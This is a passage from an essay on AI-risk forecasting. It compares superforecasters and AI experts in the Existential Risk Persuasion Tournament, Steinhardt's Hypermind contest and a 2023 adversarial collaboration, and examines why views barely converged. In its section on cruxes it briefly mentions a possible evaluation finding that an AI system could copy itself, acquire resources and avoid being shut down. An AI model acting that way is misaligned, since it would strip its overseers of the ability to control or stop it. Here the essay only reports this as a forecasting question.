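Ezra Karger, who ran the tournament with Tetlock and others, describes its stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each included both groups. Finally, every team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote out their reasons at each stage, and produced more than five million words.

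Participants could earn money for accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay them. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) explains that for the long-run questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Participants also voted for the teammates who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

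Reciprocal scoring paid a forecaster with an insight she could not explain to predict what people without it would say, because the other forecasters would not share it. The prizes for explanation at least gave her a reason to try to put the insight into words.

### The experts moved and the superforecasters did not

The organisers asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

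| Group | Private forecast at the start | Forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but only because the experts lowered their estimate. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, moving slightly further from the experts' initial estimate. If the experts had given them a reason for alarm that outsiders lacked, the superforecasters' estimate should have gone up. At the end, the experts still thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

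Even the experts' change may have had little to do with the debate. Karger says people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time, which could have reassured the experts. He calls persuasion in the tournament "largely a wash".

He also describes some of the arguments. An expert would say she had based her forecast on the estimates of Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a book about existential risks. A superforecaster would reply that this was one man's opinion, not evidence, and they would get no further. On other questions, someone would point out a fact a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate would change the forecast. So participants could pass on facts in writing but couldn't get others to defer to an authority they didn't already trust.

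The AI experts did not converge among themselves either. One question was when an AI system would first meet four criteria, such as passing a two-hour conversation test against a determined examiner. Over the tournament, the spread of answers fell by 38% among the superforecasters but rose by 35% among the AI experts. Only nine AI experts answered, so two or three people could have caused the increase. But if working on AI had given them all the same picture of its future, months of discussion should have brought their answers closer together.

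The long-run forecasts are also less reliable than they look. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance for before 2100. The later deadline includes the earlier one, so some superforecasters must have contradicted themselves. Members of the public were even less consistent. In a separate survey, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they gave odds instead of a percentage.

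### What happened by mid-2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

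On four measures of AI progress, however, the experts did better. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
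| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the Olympiad, the experts' squared error was (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 and the superforecasters' was (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95. The experts did better, but both groups did much worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The experts had expected a gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

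The four results are a reason to trust the experts more about AI, but as evidence they are closer in strength to one result than to four. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the other three results between 2.2 and 3.5 times. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so someone who was right about that would probably do well on every question.

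The AI experts may also have been lucky in their optimism. The tournament asked about clean energy too, and there the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists may expect their own technology to do well, as the Google employees who bet on their own projects did. However, there were only nine climate experts, and they were different people from the AI experts.

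Neither the typical expert nor the typical forecaster beat two very simple methods, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The questions suited these methods, since many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend, which is about as explicit as knowledge can be.

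Participants who forecast the short-run questions well were as worried about the long run as those who forecast them badly. Karger had said before the results came in that they might reveal little about the long run. People who disagreed about extinction had made similar forecasts for the next few years, perhaps because an exponential curve looks nearly flat at first.

A question that resolves in 2030 may be more informative. AI experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters, by 99 to 91. The experts' figure comes from just five people.

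### Steinhardt's contest

The superforecasters had been warned that AI might improve faster than they forecast. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had created the MATH test, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests as of 30 June in each of the next four years, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each test.

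*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters predicted the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and it scored 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best model scored 68%. AI also did somewhat better than they expected at recognising what happens in videos, and somewhat worse at recognising images altered to fool it.

The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline. The previous best score was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Even so, they gave far too little probability to a sudden jump.

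Aschenbrenner says in *Situational Awareness* that the median machine-learning researcher was more pessimistic than these forecasters. The claim seems to come from Steinhardt, who says it was probably true but had no recorded forecasts to check it against. He relied on his own surprise, his impression that he was more optimistic than most colleagues, and remarks such as one person's complaint that MATH was too hard to be worth having.

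A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the forecasts he had published in July 2022. The result on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the result on MMLU at the 66th, so both were well within the range he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated the MMLU result.

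Steinhardt also compared the experts and superforecasters from the persuasion tournament. Their forecasts were for 2024, which had not arrived, so he used the latest Metaculus forecasts in place of actual results. Results should exceed a good forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the result on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The figures for the AI experts were 15% and 30%. The experts also did better than the superforecasters when the actual results came in.

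The researchers' apparent improvement since 2022 comes from comparing different people doing different things. The pessimism Steinhardt remembered came from hallway conversations. In the tournament, researchers who had volunteered to forecast wrote down numbers and could win money. He suspects that the extra effort helped, and that researchers who agree to forecast tend to be better at it.

Part of the experts' advantage was that they knew the latest results. In their first forecasts, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, because they had not taken account of the recent 50% result. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress, but the superforecasters still underestimated it. They found it easier to learn the latest score than to judge how fast scores would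 keep rising.

At least one participant in both contests knew much more, but he declined to forecast MMLU because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. When he said so under Steinhardt's post, another reader objected that a forecasting contest should include such information. A third person replied that people with secret information owe it to the company not to reveal it. The scores therefore leave out a forecast that would probably have been nearly perfect, for a reason unrelated to tacit knowledge.

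Steinhardt did put his own expertise into writing. Before the results came in, he published a list of ways models might improve at mathematics and guessed how many points each would add. He identified most of the causes correctly, but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. Anyone could read the list and argue with it, and he could learn from what he had left out.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

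When the tournament's results came out in July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was not enough to absorb them. The organisers had already run a project that could test this idea, bringing together a smaller group in April and May 2023 to discuss only AI.

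The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasons well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement recommended 11 people who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and met in video calls. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

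This time the question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One said they had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. The sceptics hardly moved as a group, since about as many lowered their forecasts as raised them. They also disagreed with each other far more than the medians suggest, and the highest forecast among them was 30 million times the lowest.

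The two groups agreed more than one might expect. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would lead to extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years.

They disagreed about what would happen between those dates. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

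Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried participants from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see an AI system do something dangerous.

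The organisers asked both sides to look for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to reduce a typical disagreement only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

### Why so few people changed their minds

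The worried experts may have known something they could not put into words. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the 2022 tournament, wrote that he had almost forgotten that intelligent people thought recent progress was mostly hype. He was "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped". This resembles what Collins found among the laser builders, who did not know which facts a newcomer would need. But McCluskey might have been able to explain his view with more preparation, so his knowledge was probably relational.

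According to the organisers, each side in the 2023 project could summarise the other's arguments well. This is evidence that the disagreement was not a simple misunderstanding, though a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's opening point, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. A good summary also does not rule out tacit knowledge, since Ryle's bad chess player could recite the maxims too. Collins learned to think like a physicist over years of conversation, far longer than the project's 80 hours.

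Two other facts count against this explanation. Many of the worried participants in 2023 studied AI safety or did general AI research, so it is unclear how many had experience building large models. People with similar experience also disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that colleagues with similar training often reach very different conclusions about AI from the same data. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which makes it weaker evidence, but the widening spread among the tournament's AI experts supports the same conclusion.

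Different starting assumptions explain more. Suppose a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and a worried person who gives it 25% both see evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should go up to about 1% and the worried person to about 77%, which widens the gap between them from 25 percentage points to 76. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the evidence would have to be more than 300 times as likely if catastrophe were coming, and very few arguments are that strong.

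A starting assumption can itself come from experience, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow for "difficult-to-articulate worldviews" as well as reasoned argument and bias. But the assumptions they describe, about slow change and extinct mammals, can each be stated in a sentence. The participants still could not show the other side why their assumptions were the right place to start.

Weak incentives probably mattered too. The organisers could reward people for persuading others, but not for being right about 2100, and nobody lost anything by refusing to change their mind. Some participants said afterwards that they were tired by the time the experts and superforecasters met. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for confirmation of what they already believe when no feedback can embarrass them. They found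 that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. The second finding fits badly with the idea that these people had a rare insight, since they would then expect others not to share it.

Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for the 2023 project's results, because the median sceptic spent the equivalent of two working weeks on it.

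The remaining possibility is that the arguments were not good enough. One reader of the 2023 results argued that if a long argument about the future fails to persuade intelligent people with a record of accurate forecasts, it is probably too weak to outweigh the poor record of such arguments in general. This is a fair criticism of the worried group's case, but it also applies to the sceptics, whose appeal to slow change persuaded no one either. The superforecasters also earned their record on questions about elections and prices, and their forecasts about AI have so far been less accurate than the experts'.

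The two sides probably continued to disagree mainly because they started from different assumptions and heard no argument strong enough to overcome them. The evidence for tacit knowledge is weak, but neither project was designed to detect it.

### Results that would have told the explanations apart

The organisers could have tested for tacit knowledge directly by dividing superforecasters at random into two groups. One would spend three months at an AI company, sitting in on meetings and helping to train small models, while the other spent the same time reading the best written accounts of the field. Both would then forecast AI progress over the following year. If the group at the company forecast better, they would have learned something the documents did not convey. If they became more worried about extinction but forecast no better, they would probably just have picked up their colleagues'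 opinions. The company would have to keep unreleased results from them, because private information could also improve their forecasts.

To test for different starting assumptions, the organisers could use forecasts they already have. The sceptics in 2023 gave about a 1% chance that METR would find the dangerous abilities by 2030, and said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. On those figures, AI causes a catastrophe in 100 of 100,000 possible worlds. METR makes the finding in 1,000 worlds, 10 of which end in catastrophe. The sceptics were therefore treating the finding as about ten times as likely in catastrophic worlds (10%) as in the others (about 1%). If the worried participants' answers imply a similar ratio, the two sides agree about what the evidence would mean and differ only in their starting assumptions. A very different ratio would mean that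 they disagree about how AI works.

The organisers could test whether higher pay makes forecasts converge more by offering half of the participants ten times as much for accuracy on questions that resolve within a year, then comparing the two groups.

The quality of the arguments is the easiest to check, because the 2022 tournament recorded forecasts before and after the teams merged. If the superforecasters' forecasts on the resolved AI questions became more accurate after they read the experts' reasons, the experts must have put some of what they knew into writing. Because everyone also had more time to learn from the news, the ideal comparison would be with superforecasters who stayed on their own, but the tournament merged all the teams. The organisers could instead compare the AI questions with questions on which the experts wrote very little.
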